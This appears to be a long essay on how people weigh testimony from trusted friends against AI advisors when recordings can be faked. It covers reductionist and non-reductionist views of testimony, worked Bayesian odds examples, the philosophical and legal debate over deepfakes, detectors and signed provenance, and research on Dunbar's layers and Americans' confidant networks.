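# How people divide trust between those they know and AI advisors when recordings can no longer be checked

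## Testimony, trust and the choice between sources

Most of what people believe about the world comes from others. Parents, doctors, newspapers and strangers giving directions tell them things they have no practical way of working out alone. Philosophers call such statements testimony, and the epistemology of testimony is the study of when a hearer is right to accept them. For about a century, photographs, audio and video have helped keep people honest in their testimony, a role the philosopher Regina Rini calls an "epistemic backstop". In the past few years, software has become able to fake such recordings cheaply, and many people have begun to put their questions to AI assistants.

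Suppose a video goes round a small town. In it, a councillor in a car park offers to sell her vote to a property developer. One resident has a friend who was standing beside the councillor and the developer, and the friend says she made no such offer. The resident then gives the clip to an AI assistant, which says the video is probably genuine.

Whom should the resident believe, and whom will most people in that position believe? The friend was there, which counts for a lot, but she may be fond of the councillor. The assistant has no stake in town politics, but it did not witness what happened in the car park, and its answer is based on the clip and on patterns in its training data.

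### Testimony, reliance and trust

In philosophy, testimony happens whenever one person tells another something, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018) includes a doctor's diagnosis and a newspaper report alongside a friend's news. Some philosophers prefer a narrower definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, C. A. J. Coady required that the speaker have the competence to state the matter truly and that the statement be evidence for it. Critics answered that someone whom everybody knows to be hopeless on a subject still testifies about it, only badly. A workable definition that covers both good and bad testimony is a statement offered as true, which a hearer may believe because the speaker said it. The friend's denial plainly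 fits this definition, but whether the assistant's answer does depends on whether a program can offer anything as true.

To rely on a source is to act or believe on the expectation that it will perform well. Trust goes further, because people who trust someone can be "betrayed, or at least let down", as Annette Baier wrote in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In her example, Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had only been relying on his routine. People often rely on and trust the same person. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep poison off the shelves, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed.

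Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Baier's answer was the other person's good will. Critics reply that people trust strangers without assuming any particular good will, and a few theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, treat trust as only a judgement that the risk is low. For this report, trust means reliance that also expects the source to honour one's dependence on it, so that failure can count as betrayal. This definition leaves the source's motive open but still distinguishes a friend from a slapdash tax adviser whose boss audits all his work, an example from Duncan Pritchard's *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026). The audits give a client good reason to rely on the adviser's figures, but no reason to trust him.

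Trust is also limited by subject. The resident may trust the friend about what happened in the car park and ignore her views on tax law. Trust also tends to shrink as checking grows. Someone who verifies every statement a colleague makes may be relying on the colleague but hardly trusts them. A person's trusted circle is the few sources whose word that person accepts on important matters without a separate check. It might include a spouse, a doctor or a well-informed cousin. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine in Baier's sense, but a machine could enter the circle through reliance alone, because its user stops checking what it says.

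### How a language model produces an answer

An AI advisor is a conversational AI system that someone consults for information or advice. *On trusting chatbots* (P. D. Magnus, 2025) gives a nontechnical description of the large language model underneath it. Developers train the model on very large collections of text until it can predict which word is likely to follow a string of words. To write an answer, the program starts with the user's question, adds a likely next word, and predicts again from the longer string until the answer is complete. The string also includes earlier turns of the conversation, so the same question can get different answers on different days or when different text comes before it.

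Prediction from raw text is only the first stage. Developers then adjust the model, partly by having people rate its answers. Recent gains in ability come increasingly from this later work, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on a yearly international assessment of AI. Many assistants can also search the web or take in images and video, such as the resident's clip, and base their predictions on this material too. An assistant produces the sentence "this is probably genuine" by the same procedure as any other sentence, and only testing could show how often the clips it describes this way are genuine.

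Magnus concludes from the mechanism that a chatbot represents how people talk about the world and has no independent connection to the world itself. His ChatGPT examples date from 2023, and "hallucinations", or fluent falsehoods, are now less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the same assessment. But performance is still uneven. According to heise online, the assessment found that models that excel in complex settings can fail at counting objects. Someone with a single question about a single clip therefore cannot tell from a model's good average whether the answer they receive is wrong.

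### Two views of why testimony justifies belief

David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), held that testimony deserves no special treatment. "A wise man, therefore, proportions his belief to the evidence", and the evidence for a witness's word is past experience of witnesses. People have found that reports usually match the facts, partly because people have fairly good memories, commonly incline towards the truth, and feel shame when caught lying. Hume thought that without these discoveries nobody would trust testimony at all. He also thought hearers should be suspicious when witnesses contradict one another, are few, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or insist too forcefully. The resident already faces a contradiction, and if the friend campaigned for the councillor, the friend also has an interest.

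Hume's modern successors are called reductionists because they reduce the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if the hearer has positive reasons, not themselves based on other testimony, to think the testimony reliable, and has no outstanding reason for doubt. Roughly, the hearer reasons that because the speaker, or people like her, have usually been right about such things, what she says now is probably right too.

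Reductionism about testimony has two versions. Global reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. This is hard to get, because checking Alice means consulting Bill, checking Bill means consulting Carly, and the chain eventually returns to Alice or never ends. Local reductionists ask only for evidence about a particular speaker on a particular kind of occasion, which is easier to get. If a friend reports having a new puppy, the listener can go and see it, and after enough such checks the friend has a track record. The local version has trouble with cases where the listener has no track record to rely on. Small children have none for their parents, yet surely they learn from them. A traveller who asks a passer-by the way to the hotel has none either, and most people think the traveller may believe the answer, though some reductionists reply that the setting itself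 supplies evidence.

Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that trust is innate, and his main evidence was children. If trust came from experience, he reasoned, it would grow as experience grew. But if it is "the gift of Nature, it will be strongest in childhood" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and experience will then restrain it. Reid thought the second pattern was obviously the true one. He attributed it to two matching dispositions, one to tell the truth and one to believe what others tell us. He thought the disposition to tell the truth was so strong that even the greatest liars speak truth a hundred times for every lie (modernised edition, Early Modern Texts).

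Under non-reductionism, a hearer may believe what a speaker says by default, unless there is an unanswered reason for doubt. Critics usually object that this permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher who works on testimony, imagined aliens dropping a notebook, apparently in English, which records that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no specific reason to disbelieve it, but also doesn't know whether the marks are really English, or whether aliens joke, keep diaries or write novels. Lackey concludes that the reader should not believe it. Committed non-reductionists can reply that they have the opposite intuition. Other non-reductionists add that hearers have a duty to stay alert for warning signs, which brings their view fairly close to that of their opponents. Elizabeth Fricker has proposed a compromise in which adults, but not young children, need positive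 reasons to believe what they are told.

The alien notebook is a useful case because an AI advisor is also a new kind of speaker. We can ask what its hearers need before settling whether it really asserts anything because, as *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) points out, the dispute between the two schools concerns only the hearer's side. For a reductionist, the hard step is "people like her have usually been right". The long human record does not carry over to a language model, since it is in human beings that experience has found memory, honesty and shame. So the hearer has to build a new record, subject by subject.

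Magnus argues that the familiar shortcuts for judging a source work badly with language models. People who can write like physicists generally know some physics, so style is decent evidence about a human author, but a model trained to reproduce expert prose will write like a physicist whether or not its physics is right. Another shortcut is to test a source on what one already knows and then trust it on slightly less familiar matters. This works with a person because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where one's own did. But ChatGPT gave Magnus a fairly good account of a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and then a terrible one of a closely related but little-known thesis. This is a real objection to the shortcuts, but someone could still use the slower method of checking many answers to one kind of question and counting how many were right, and a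 reductionist would have to accept the result.

Non-reductionists must decide whether default trust extends to AI assistants. Reid based that default on a natural truthfulness in speakers, which matched the listener's readiness to believe. Read strictly, his argument covers only human beings. A looser reading would extend it to anything that answers in plain language, at least until some reason for doubt turns up. In the car-park case there is already a reason for doubt, because the friend and the assistant contradict each other. Neither reductionists nor non-reductionists would let the resident simply accept one of the reports. They disagree about the far more common case in which nobody contradicts the assistant.

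### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Once the default is gone, the resident has to weigh one report against another, and there is a standard piece of arithmetic for that. Bayes' rule is simplest when one works in odds, that is, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. In symbols, for a claim H and a report E:

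P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

In an invented case, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a shop is closed today, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A friend says it is closed. She says "closed" 90% of the time when the shop is closed and 5% of the time when it is open, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The new odds are 0.25 × 18 = 4.5, or 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%.

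The result depends heavily on how often the friend says "closed" when the shop is open. Suppose she still says it 90% of the time when the shop is closed, but is gloomy and also says it 60% of the time when the shop is open. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the probability that the shop is closed rises only to about 27%. The starting probability also matters, which is Hume's point that an unusual event needs stronger testimony. If the chance of closure had been 1% at the outset, the original friend, with her ratio of 18, would have raised it to about 15%.

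Suppose an AI assistant then answers "open", and that it gives this answer 80% of the time when the shop is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. Its answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.80, or one quarter, for the claim that the shop is closed. Multiplying the friend's 4.5 by a quarter gives odds of 1.125, or a probability of about 53% that the shop is closed. The two answers nearly cancel out, though the friend's counts slightly more. Multiplying is valid only if the sources err independently. If the assistant had taken its answer from an old post by the same friend, it would add little or nothing.

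The rule does not specify where the percentages come from, which reopens the old dispute. A reductionist wants them to come from observation, while a non-reductionist could be understood as allowing a speaker a ratio comfortably above 1 before any observation. For the councillor's video, the relevant percentages are hard to get either way. One is how often this friend would deny a true accusation against someone she likes. If she nearly always would, her denial has a ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's mind, however honest she is about shops. Another is how often this assistant passes a fake as probably genuine, which few people in the town will know.

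### What people will do and what they should do

People will still believe someone when recordings can no longer be checked. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people already treat AI output about facts and analysis as testimony, even while they dismiss the same systems' output about their own inner states. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that users tend to trust an answer more when it is fluent, long and human-sounding, even if it is inaccurate. *Lighthouse* (2026), a paper on a digital assistant for civil rights archives, cites earlier work which found that adding citations to a chatbot's answers significantly raised users' trust in the answers, even when the experimenters had generated the citations at random.

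The random citations raised trust in the answers without making them more likely to be true, which shows why evidence about what people do cannot settle what they should do. Similarly, a survey in which most people believed the assistant over the friend would be evidence about those people, but not about whether the councillor was guilty. Pritchard draws the same distinction when he grants that people often trust generative AI as they would trust a person, but argues that they are mistaken to do so.

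Proof that the assistant is right about videos 95% of the time would give the resident a reason to listen to it, but would not show that the neighbours will. They may not have heard of the result, or may find it unthinkable to believe a program over someone they have known since school. The outcome of one case also does not show who reasoned well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, for instance because it rests on good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded, meaning that the trusted person is in fact trustworthy. A resident with twenty years of evidence that the friend is honest could be justified in believing her even the one time she lies.

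Arguments about what people should do sometimes draw on facts about human behaviour, but they also require a further premise. Psychologists have evidence that people are poor at telling when a particular statement is false. Some philosophers use this evidence against local reductionism. They argue that if a justified hearer must be good at spotting unreliable speakers, then hardly anyone is justified in believing what they hear, so the standard must be too high. This conclusion assumes that ordinary people can usually meet the correct standard. A reductionist can accept the psychology, reject that assumption, and conclude that people have fewer justified beliefs than they thought.

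## How recordings keep testimony honest, and what changes when they can be faked

Twenty years ago the resident could have settled the dispute about the councillor by watching the video. Clear footage would very likely have outweighed a friend's denial. The friend's word counts for more now because the clip might be a deepfake, a recording that machine-learning software has generated or altered to show something that never happened. Philosophers and lawyers give very different answers about how much recordings used to help keep testimony honest and how much of that help is lost when they can be faked.

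### Rini's argument

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, starts from the norms that make testimony usable. Anyone who testifies implies that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about. People who keep breaking these norms get a reputation as liars or idiots, and fear of this gives even people without good will a reason to be careful. But they get that reputation only if someone catches them, and recordings have helped people do so for about five generations.

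Sometimes a recording corrects false testimony after the fact, which Rini calls acute correction. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior Japanese official, denied harassing a reporter, who then released the audio from her phone. Recordings can also sort out honest confusion. Thousands of people saw the assassination of John F. Kennedy and disagreed about the shots, and Abraham Zapruder's home film gave investigators something to fit the accounts to. (Even that film may have misled them. On one theory the first shot came before Zapruder started filming.)

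Rini thinks recordings have a larger effect before anyone testifies. People who describe a public event know that a phone or a security camera may have caught it, so they have a reason to describe it accurately. In 2017, Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. Comey testified knowing that tapes might exist, and many observers believed him more when Trump produced none. This deterrent works much better for public events than for private life, since few people expect to be recorded at home.

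Convincing fakes weaken both effects, even when they fool no one. Rini imagines Nixon claiming that someone had used software to fake his voice on the tapes. That would have been absurd in 1974, but if a politician said it today, some reasonable people would hesitate. She calls such an episode a backstop crisis. After a few of them, the public learns that recordings can't settle disputes, and so do people who are thinking of lying. Suppose a witness thinks there is a 40% chance that a camera caught the event and a 95% chance that people would believe the footage over her. A lie then carries a 38% risk of exposure. If the chance of being filmed stays the same but people would believe the footage only half the time, the risk falls to 20%.

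Rini draws on the philosophy of photography to explain why recordings could serve as a check on testimony. In a Berlin museum she saw a painting of a Sicilian temple she had visited, and it looked wrong to her. A photograph showed that the painter had moved the temple to improve the view. A painting is only as reliable as the painter's skill and honesty, so it works like testimony, whereas a photograph seemed to work more like seeing. She argues that deepfakes turn recordings into another form of testimony, like paintings, so they can no longer provide an independent check on what people say.

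The weakest premise is the factual claim that false testimony has declined since recording became widespread. Rini says she suspects this is true, but she supports it with cases and no figures. The cases are much better evidence that recordings correct false testimony than that they deter it. Nixon, for example, lied even though he had installed the recording system himself.

### Fallis on the information in a video

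The philosopher Don Fallis raises a similar worry without relying on deterrence. People cannot be everywhere, and in *Seeing is not believing* he writes that video is often "the next best thing" to seeing an event directly. *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the philosophical literature, sets out Fallis's main argument, that fakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. A signal carries information about a state of the world when the signal is more probable if that state holds than if it does not, and the bigger the difference, the more information it carries. Fallis compares this to the coral snake, whose red, yellow and black stripes indicate that it is venomous. If harmless king snakes with similar stripes become common, the stripes give a hiker less information, even on a real coral snake.

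This is the likelihood ratio from the odds form of Bayes' rule, so an invented case can show the size of the loss. Suppose a rumour has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. If it is true, there is a 50% chance that a video of the event will turn up. If it is false, there is a 0.5% chance that someone will have gone to the trouble of faking one. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.005 = 100, and when a video does turn up:

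odds = 1/9 × 100 = 11.1, a probability of about 92%

Now suppose that faking becomes cheap and the 0.5% rises to 25%. The ratio falls to 0.50 / 0.25 = 2, and the same video gives:

odds = 1/9 × 2 = 0.22, a probability of about 18%

When recordings can be faked, sensible viewers will mostly withhold belief from footage, even though it may well be genuine. Fallis therefore counts lost true beliefs as a harm, along with new false ones.

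A ratio of 2 is a severe assumption, though, because it means that one false rumour in four comes with a convincing video. That might hold for accusations against a hated candidate in the last week of an election, but it is unlikely to hold for a report that the library has flooded, which nobody gains by faking. If a false rumour has only a 5% chance of coming with a fake video, the ratio is 10, and the probability that the rumour is true rises to about 53% once a video appears. The damage therefore depends on who would want to fake the event as well as on how good the software is. The councillor's video is harder to trust than one of a flooded library, since she presumably has opponents.

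*Real Fakes* argues that fakes may also deprive people of knowledge even when they don't change what people believe. Philosophers often illustrate the idea with a driver in a county full of fake fronts built to look like barns. He happens to look at the only real barn and thinks "that's a barn". He is right, but he could so easily have been wrong that many philosophers deny he knows it. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* applies the same worry to people who watch a genuine clip, and warns that a loss of trust would weaken the justification that videos provide in general.

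### The people behind the image

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, denies that recordings ever had the independence Rini gives them. He treats recordings as instruments, like thermometers. Someone who reads a thermometer does not trust any particular person, but relies on people to design, make and maintain thermometers properly. Likewise, people who believe a news photograph rely on a profession that punishes members who doctor their pictures. On this view, deepfakes make an imperfect practice less reliable but do not turn recordings into a different kind of evidence, because people were already breaking the rules with misleading edits, false captions and altered playback speeds.

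A good deal of history supports Habgood-Coote. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold portraits with ghosts in them, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" After the Paris Commune of 1871, Eugène Appert photographed actors, pasted the heads of Communards onto their bodies, and sold the results as pictures of atrocities. Film-makers used toy boats to stage naval battles of the Spanish-American War. Newspaper photographers later built a professional identity around accuracy and made "faker" an insult, and by the 1930s manipulation had become less common. Habgood-Coote would like to see a similar change now, with social penalties for passing off deepfakes as real, bans on the forums that trade in them, and less money in making them.

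This history shows that trust in a medium can recover after a period of easy faking. But the recovery took decades, and it happened among professionals with names and employers. Much of Rini's backstop consists of recordings from strangers' phones, and anonymous uploaders don't risk their careers by posting fakes. A norm also depends on somebody noticing when people break it, and Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) raise this objection in *Deepest Fakes* about fakes that nobody can distinguish from real footage. In 2023, Habgood-Coote could still point out that most deepfakes were poor, such as one of Volodymyr Zelensky with his head off-centre on his neck. Deepfakes were bound to improve, and quality may not be decisive anyway. Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that a fake's believability doesn't necessarily depend on its technical finish.

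Rini anticipated the comparison with doctored photographs, and her best answer is that people could check a suspicious photograph against video. They could also check one video against another. In 2016, Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and said that no camera had caught it. Journalists found two recordings from different angles, which were convincing because nobody could have faked two matching videos overnight. Once software can do that, there is no point in demanding footage, and no other medium can be used to check video the way video was used to check photographs.

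Keith Raymond Harris, another philosopher, replies that a video's value as evidence comes partly from its source. Viewers can distrust clips from unknown accounts and still believe footage from a broadcaster with a good record. A forger can put a broadcaster's logo on a fake, but cannot easily get it onto the broadcaster's own channel. Diamantis and colleagues accept this as a step forward, but point out that the broadcaster, which can rely on what its own crews film, must still decide whether to believe clips sent in by the public. Habgood-Coote notes that Rini would probably take Harris's reply as a concession, since people already rank testimony by who supplied it.

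On a non-reductionist view, it might be tolerable for a recording to become testimony. Cavedon-Taylor observes that people accept photographs much as they accept what others tell them, by default and until they have a reason for doubt. He also draws on the philosopher Richard Moran's point that a photograph is just as good a record if the photographer turns out never to have meant it as one, whereas a speaker's words lose their force as testimony if he turns out not to have meant them. Deepfakes erode that contrast, because someone who learns that the uploader of a clip never meant it as a true record now has a reason to discount it.

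Habgood-Coote replies in a footnote that perhaps testimony never needed an outside check, because witnesses can check one another. A recording that counted only as one more witness would still be useful in such a system. This seems right for many everyday disputes, where two people who have not spoken to each other tell the same story. It works less well when many witnesses disagree, as in the Kennedy case, or when nobody wants to believe the only witness.

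Cavedon-Taylor also finds in several recent papers the optimistic argument that deepfakes may put an end to themselves. A forger needs an audience that believes videos, so if fakes destroy that belief, forgers lose their reason to make them. This would limit the number of people deceived, but it would do little for Rini's problem, because forgers would give up only after the audience had stopped believing recordings.

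### What courts do with evidence that is easy to fake

Courts have had to decide whom to believe for centuries, often without recordings, and Diamantis and colleagues draw on that experience to argue that even perfect fakes are manageable. They define "deepest fakes" as costless fakes that cannot be told from authentic media by examining their content. They grant that, given such fakes, the standard philosophical answers to scepticism fail for video. Those answers dismiss as far-fetched the idea that a demon controls everything one sees, but it is not far-fetched that a party to a lawsuit faked a clip.

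They compare the problem to lying. Medieval courts relied on God to expose lies through ordeals such as carrying a hot iron, until the Church withdrew its support in 1215. Later courts barred the people they thought most likely to lie, including the parties, their spouses and anyone with a stake in the result. From the 1840s, legislatures removed these bars one by one, and jurors now hear almost everyone. Yet jurors are not good at spotting liars. Across many experiments, people correctly judge whether a statement is a lie about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The three argue that trials work despite this because jurors also learn the surrounding facts and see each side cross-examine the other's witnesses.

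Judges fitted photographs into this system in the nineteenth century. In 1882 the Supreme Court of Georgia admitted a picture of a murdered man's wound because it considered sunlight an impartial witness. The year before, New York's highest court had instead treated a photograph like a painted portrait, which a witness must confirm is a good likeness. American courts still use both approaches. Often a witness who was present swears that a video fairly shows what she saw, and the video only illustrates her testimony. Under the "silent witness" theory, someone who knows the equipment, such as the person who maintains a bank's cameras, explains why its output is reliable, and the recording then counts as evidence of what it shows.

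Deepfakes do little harm to the illustrative use, because the court is relying on the witness's testimony. They threaten the silent-witness use, which matters most when nobody else was present. Even then, a lawyer can question the technician about who had access to the files. Faked evidence has already reached court in a British custody case, where a mother submitted doctored audio that made her former husband sound dangerous to their children.

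The legal history shows that an institution can keep working when any piece of evidence might be false, but not that courts would reach the truth as often without trustworthy recordings. The article concedes that cross-examination does not always uncover the truth. Courts also have powers that the councillor's town lacks, since a judge can compel the person who filmed the clip to appear and can punish perjury. The resident has only a phone and perhaps ten minutes to judge the clip. Rini makes a related point about going back to older habits of judging testimony, from before recordings existed. Nobody alive grew up with those habits, and they developed in a world without instant global communication.

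### The liar's dividend

Fakes also help people dismiss genuine evidence against them, a benefit that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. Lawyers in several American cases have tried this argument, known as the deepfake defence, but Diamantis and colleagues find that judges have so far been sceptical of it. In one New York case a party argued that videos deserved little or no weight because they could be deepfakes, but the court gave them great weight because there was clear evidence that they were reliable. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that pictures of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake. Suspicion can have serious effects even when nobody is lying. In Gabon, opponents of President Ali Bongo, who had suffered a stroke, claimed that a video of him was machine-generated. Rini thinks it probably was not, but the accusation contributed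 to an attempted coup.

The odds rule helps to show where the dividend comes from. A guilty politician and an innocent one would both call a damaging video fake, so the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind. People should instead consider the chance that such a video would exist if the politician were innocent. Other people's fakes determine that chance, so a liar who calls a real video fake benefits from them.

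### How well people and software detect fakes

Most people cannot tell a deepfake from a real video by looking. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the experimental literature, cites research in which participants did no better than chance and overestimated how well they had done. Even experts have trouble, according to Diamantis and colleagues.

Software can look for flaws that a viewer would miss, such as a file that is the wrong size for its contents, or a pulse that does not match across different parts of the body. But forgers correct these flaws once they know about them. After researchers noticed that faces in deepfakes blinked oddly, the next fakes blinked normally. A forger can even use a detector to train the generator, adjusting it until its output passes.

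In the world where a quarter of false rumours come with a fake video, the video alone raises the rumour with a 10% prior to 18%. If a detector that is right 90% of the time about both real and fake clips classifies this one as real, the likelihood ratio becomes (0.50 × 0.90) / (0.25 × 0.10) = 18, and the rumour's probability rises to about 67%. It stays at 18% if the only check is a viewer who does no better than chance and thinks the clip looks real. A good detector is therefore worth having if its accuracy holds up on new fakes, but few users can tell whether it does. Anyone who asks an AI assistant whether a clip is real faces the same difficulty.

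Even a reliable detector leaves social problems. Rini points out that corrections rarely reach as many people as the fakes they correct. Harris objects that people who let software make the judgement give up some of their autonomy as thinkers. That loss seems modest if the software is right, but users cannot tell from the verdict when it is wrong.

### Signed provenance records

Another approach is to prove that genuine recordings are genuine. Some cameras compute a short digital fingerprint of each file as they record, and sign the fingerprint with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone with the matching public key can later check the signature. If someone has changed even one frame, the fingerprint no longer matches. Editing programs can add their own signed entries, which show viewers who cropped the picture and when. The best-known standard for such records is Content Credentials,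 from an industry group called C2PA.

A valid signature shows that a particular key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the event happened. A forger can play a deepfake on a good screen and film it with a signing camera, which Diamantis and colleagues describe as a simple workaround. People can also falsify a location stamp by feeding the device false satellite signals. And if an attacker hacks the camera, it may sign footage he has already changed. In 2018 researchers showed that they could doctor the footage on police body cameras.

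A missing signature is even weaker evidence. Many cameras do not sign their files, and websites often strip the records when users upload a video. We would expect the councillor's clip to lack a provenance record if it were fake, but also if a passer-by had filmed it on an old phone, so the ratio is close to 1. Signing would help more if nearly every camera did it, because a missing record would then need explaining.

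A provenance record is a form of vouching, because the viewer relies on the manufacturer to have protected the signing key and on the signer to have pointed the camera at something real. Habgood-Coote says that viewers of recordings have always relied on social practices in this way.

### What people can still check, and who vouches for the rest

By late 2026, "unverifiable" fairly describes one common situation, in which a person sees a clip of unknown origin and has no other evidence. The word is too strong for recordings in general. The resident can ask who filmed the video, whether the car park has its own camera, and whether the developer was in town that day. A newsroom or a court can do much more. But people can no longer verify a recording just by looking at it, or soon won't be able to.

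In terms of evidence, people must depend more on whoever vouches for a claim when video can be faked. Take the 10% rumour again, and add a friend who says she saw the event and whose word has a likelihood ratio of 18, like the friend who reported on the shop. If people already have a video from before faking was a concern, her report raises the probability only from 92% to 99.5%. With the devalued video, it raises the probability from 18% to 80%. Her report makes a much larger difference in the second case, even though she is no more reliable. This holds only if she was there, because a friend who saw the same clip and passed it on adds no new evidence.

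Rini's argument complicates this result, because the loss of recordings may also make the people who vouch less careful. Suppose the friend used to make a false report of this kind 5% of the time and now does so 15% of the time. Her ratio drops from 18 to 6, and the probability that the rumour is true rises to only 57%. Her word is still the best evidence available, though weaker than before. This effect is probably stronger for strangers than for friends, who have reasons to be honest with each other that do not depend on cameras.

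The inference is much shakier as a prediction about behaviour. It assumes that people will notice that recordings have become weaker evidence and look for a better source. But they might react in ways that don't involve relying more on a trusted friend or an expert. They might keep believing clips because they rate their own ability to spot fakes highly, believe whichever clips suit their side, or stop trying. Rini fears that people who face a flood of conflicting videos will develop a kind of learned helplessness, and the philosopher Taylor Matthews, whose work Cavedon-Taylor summarises, warns of a settled cynicism towards all such evidence.

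Not everyone has somebody to vouch for them. Rini notes that before recordings existed, members of marginalised groups were especially likely to be disbelieved, and that phone videos of police violence have let Black Americans confront a public that doubted them. If belief comes to depend on the speaker's standing, people who are already doubted have the most to lose.

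## Why people trust a small circle, and how well it serves them

If fake recordings make people depend more on whoever vouches for a claim, it matters how many people they trust to do so and how often those people are right. Most adults know hundreds of others but would take only a few at their word on anything important. Researchers have rarely measured this trusted circle directly. They have counted relationships or asked people whom they confide in, but neither is quite the same, since someone can be very close to a brother and still check everything he says about money.

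### Dunbar's layers

The best-known estimate comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. In the early 1990s he plotted the group sizes of primate species against the relative size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, and extended the line to humans. This gave a group size of about 150, now known as Dunbar's number. He argued that brain size limits how many relationships a person can maintain, because keeping track of them takes brainpower.

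Later work divided the 150 into layers. According to *Calling Dunbar's Numbers* (2016), these hold on average about 5, 15, 50 and 150 people, with each figure including the layers inside it. Emotional closeness falls from the centre outwards. Researchers call the innermost five the support clique and the fifteen the sympathy group, and a trusted circle would presumably lie within these.

Researchers often use frequency of contact as a proxy for closeness when identifying the layers. In *The Impact of COVID-19 on Twitter Ego Networks*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2025) counted the replies, mentions and retweets that 1,286 Twitter users sent to each of their contacts, and used an algorithm to sort the contacts into layers. During the lockdowns the networks grew and contacts moved into closer layers, then mostly moved back. This fits the idea that people have limited attention and give more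 of it to online contacts when they can't go out. But hostile exchanges also rose during lockdown, and someone a user argues with every day would count as close by this measure.

The number 150 has not held up well. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with newer primate data and several statistical methods. Their estimates of the average human group size ranged from 16 to 109, and the model they thought best gave 69, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 292. They concluded that "specifying any one number is futile". They also pointed out that the line predicts an average, not a maximum.

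Dunbar's defenders can still point to counts of real human networks. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists samples ranging from Christmas card lists to mobile phone records, with averages between 78 and 250 and an overall mean of about 154. But *Calling Dunbar's Numbers* notes that other counting methods put the average American's network at around 290. These estimates depend heavily on what counts as a relationship.

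The layered pattern seems better supported than the number, though it may not reveal anything special about brains. *A null model for Dunbar's circles* (2017) assumes only that people have a fixed amount of some social resource, such as time, and that strong ties use more of it than weak ones. There are then far more ways to combine a few strong ties with many weak ones than to have only strong or only weak ties, so layers appear without further assumptions. In *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* (2025), Li, Lee and colleagues asked 906 people what share of their social energy went to each layer, and the answers varied widely. This research offers a fairly modest point for the study of trust, which is that close relationships take time, so nobody can have very many.

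### The people with whom Americans discuss important matters

Sociologists use the more direct method of asking people for names. In 1985 the General Social Survey, a long-running face-to-face survey of American adults, asked people with whom they had discussed "matters important to you" in the past six months. Peter Marsden's 1987 analysis of the answers became the standard description of Americans' close networks. *Social Isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006) compared the 1985 answers with answers to the same question in 2004. The average number of confidants fell from 2.94 to 2.08. The share of people who named nobody rose from 10% to almost 25%, and the most common number of names fell from three to zero.

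This made headlines, but other sociologists doubted it. In *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* (2009), Fischer called the result almost certainly an artefact. The survey's staff had found 41 people wrongly coded as naming no one, but correcting those cases barely changed the result, and stranger anomalies remained. Among people who belonged to four or more types of organisation, 15% supposedly had no confidant in 2004, compared with under 3% in 1987. In 2002, the same survey had asked how many friends and relatives people felt close enough to for discussing personal problems. Only 5% had none, even though the question left out co-workers and family at home. Fischer suspected that people were worn out by the time they were asked for names in 2004, because the request came near the end of the interview, after a long set of questions about organisations.

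In *Models and Marginals*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2009) agreed that the 2004 data recorded too many people as having no confidants. They estimated that 208 of these 356 cases were false, along with 42 of those from 1985. After removing them, they still found that isolation had risen from about 6% to 10% and that the average number of confidants had fallen by about one.

Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin traced much of the bad data to particular interviewers, some of whom had recorded highly improbable levels of isolation, according to the abstract reprinted by Lewis (2013), in *Buddy system*. Lee and Bearman (2017) pointed to the bitter election campaign under way during the 2004 survey. The number of names people gave fell sharply around the first presidential debate, which suggests that they had begun to hear "important matters" as "politics". A separate survey, reported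 in Pew Research Center's *What is associated with the size of discussion networks?*, found that 12% of Americans had no discussion partner, much closer to the 1985 figure, but it also found an average of only 1.93 names. So the sharp rise in isolation probably never happened, but a smaller decline in the number of confidants remains possible.

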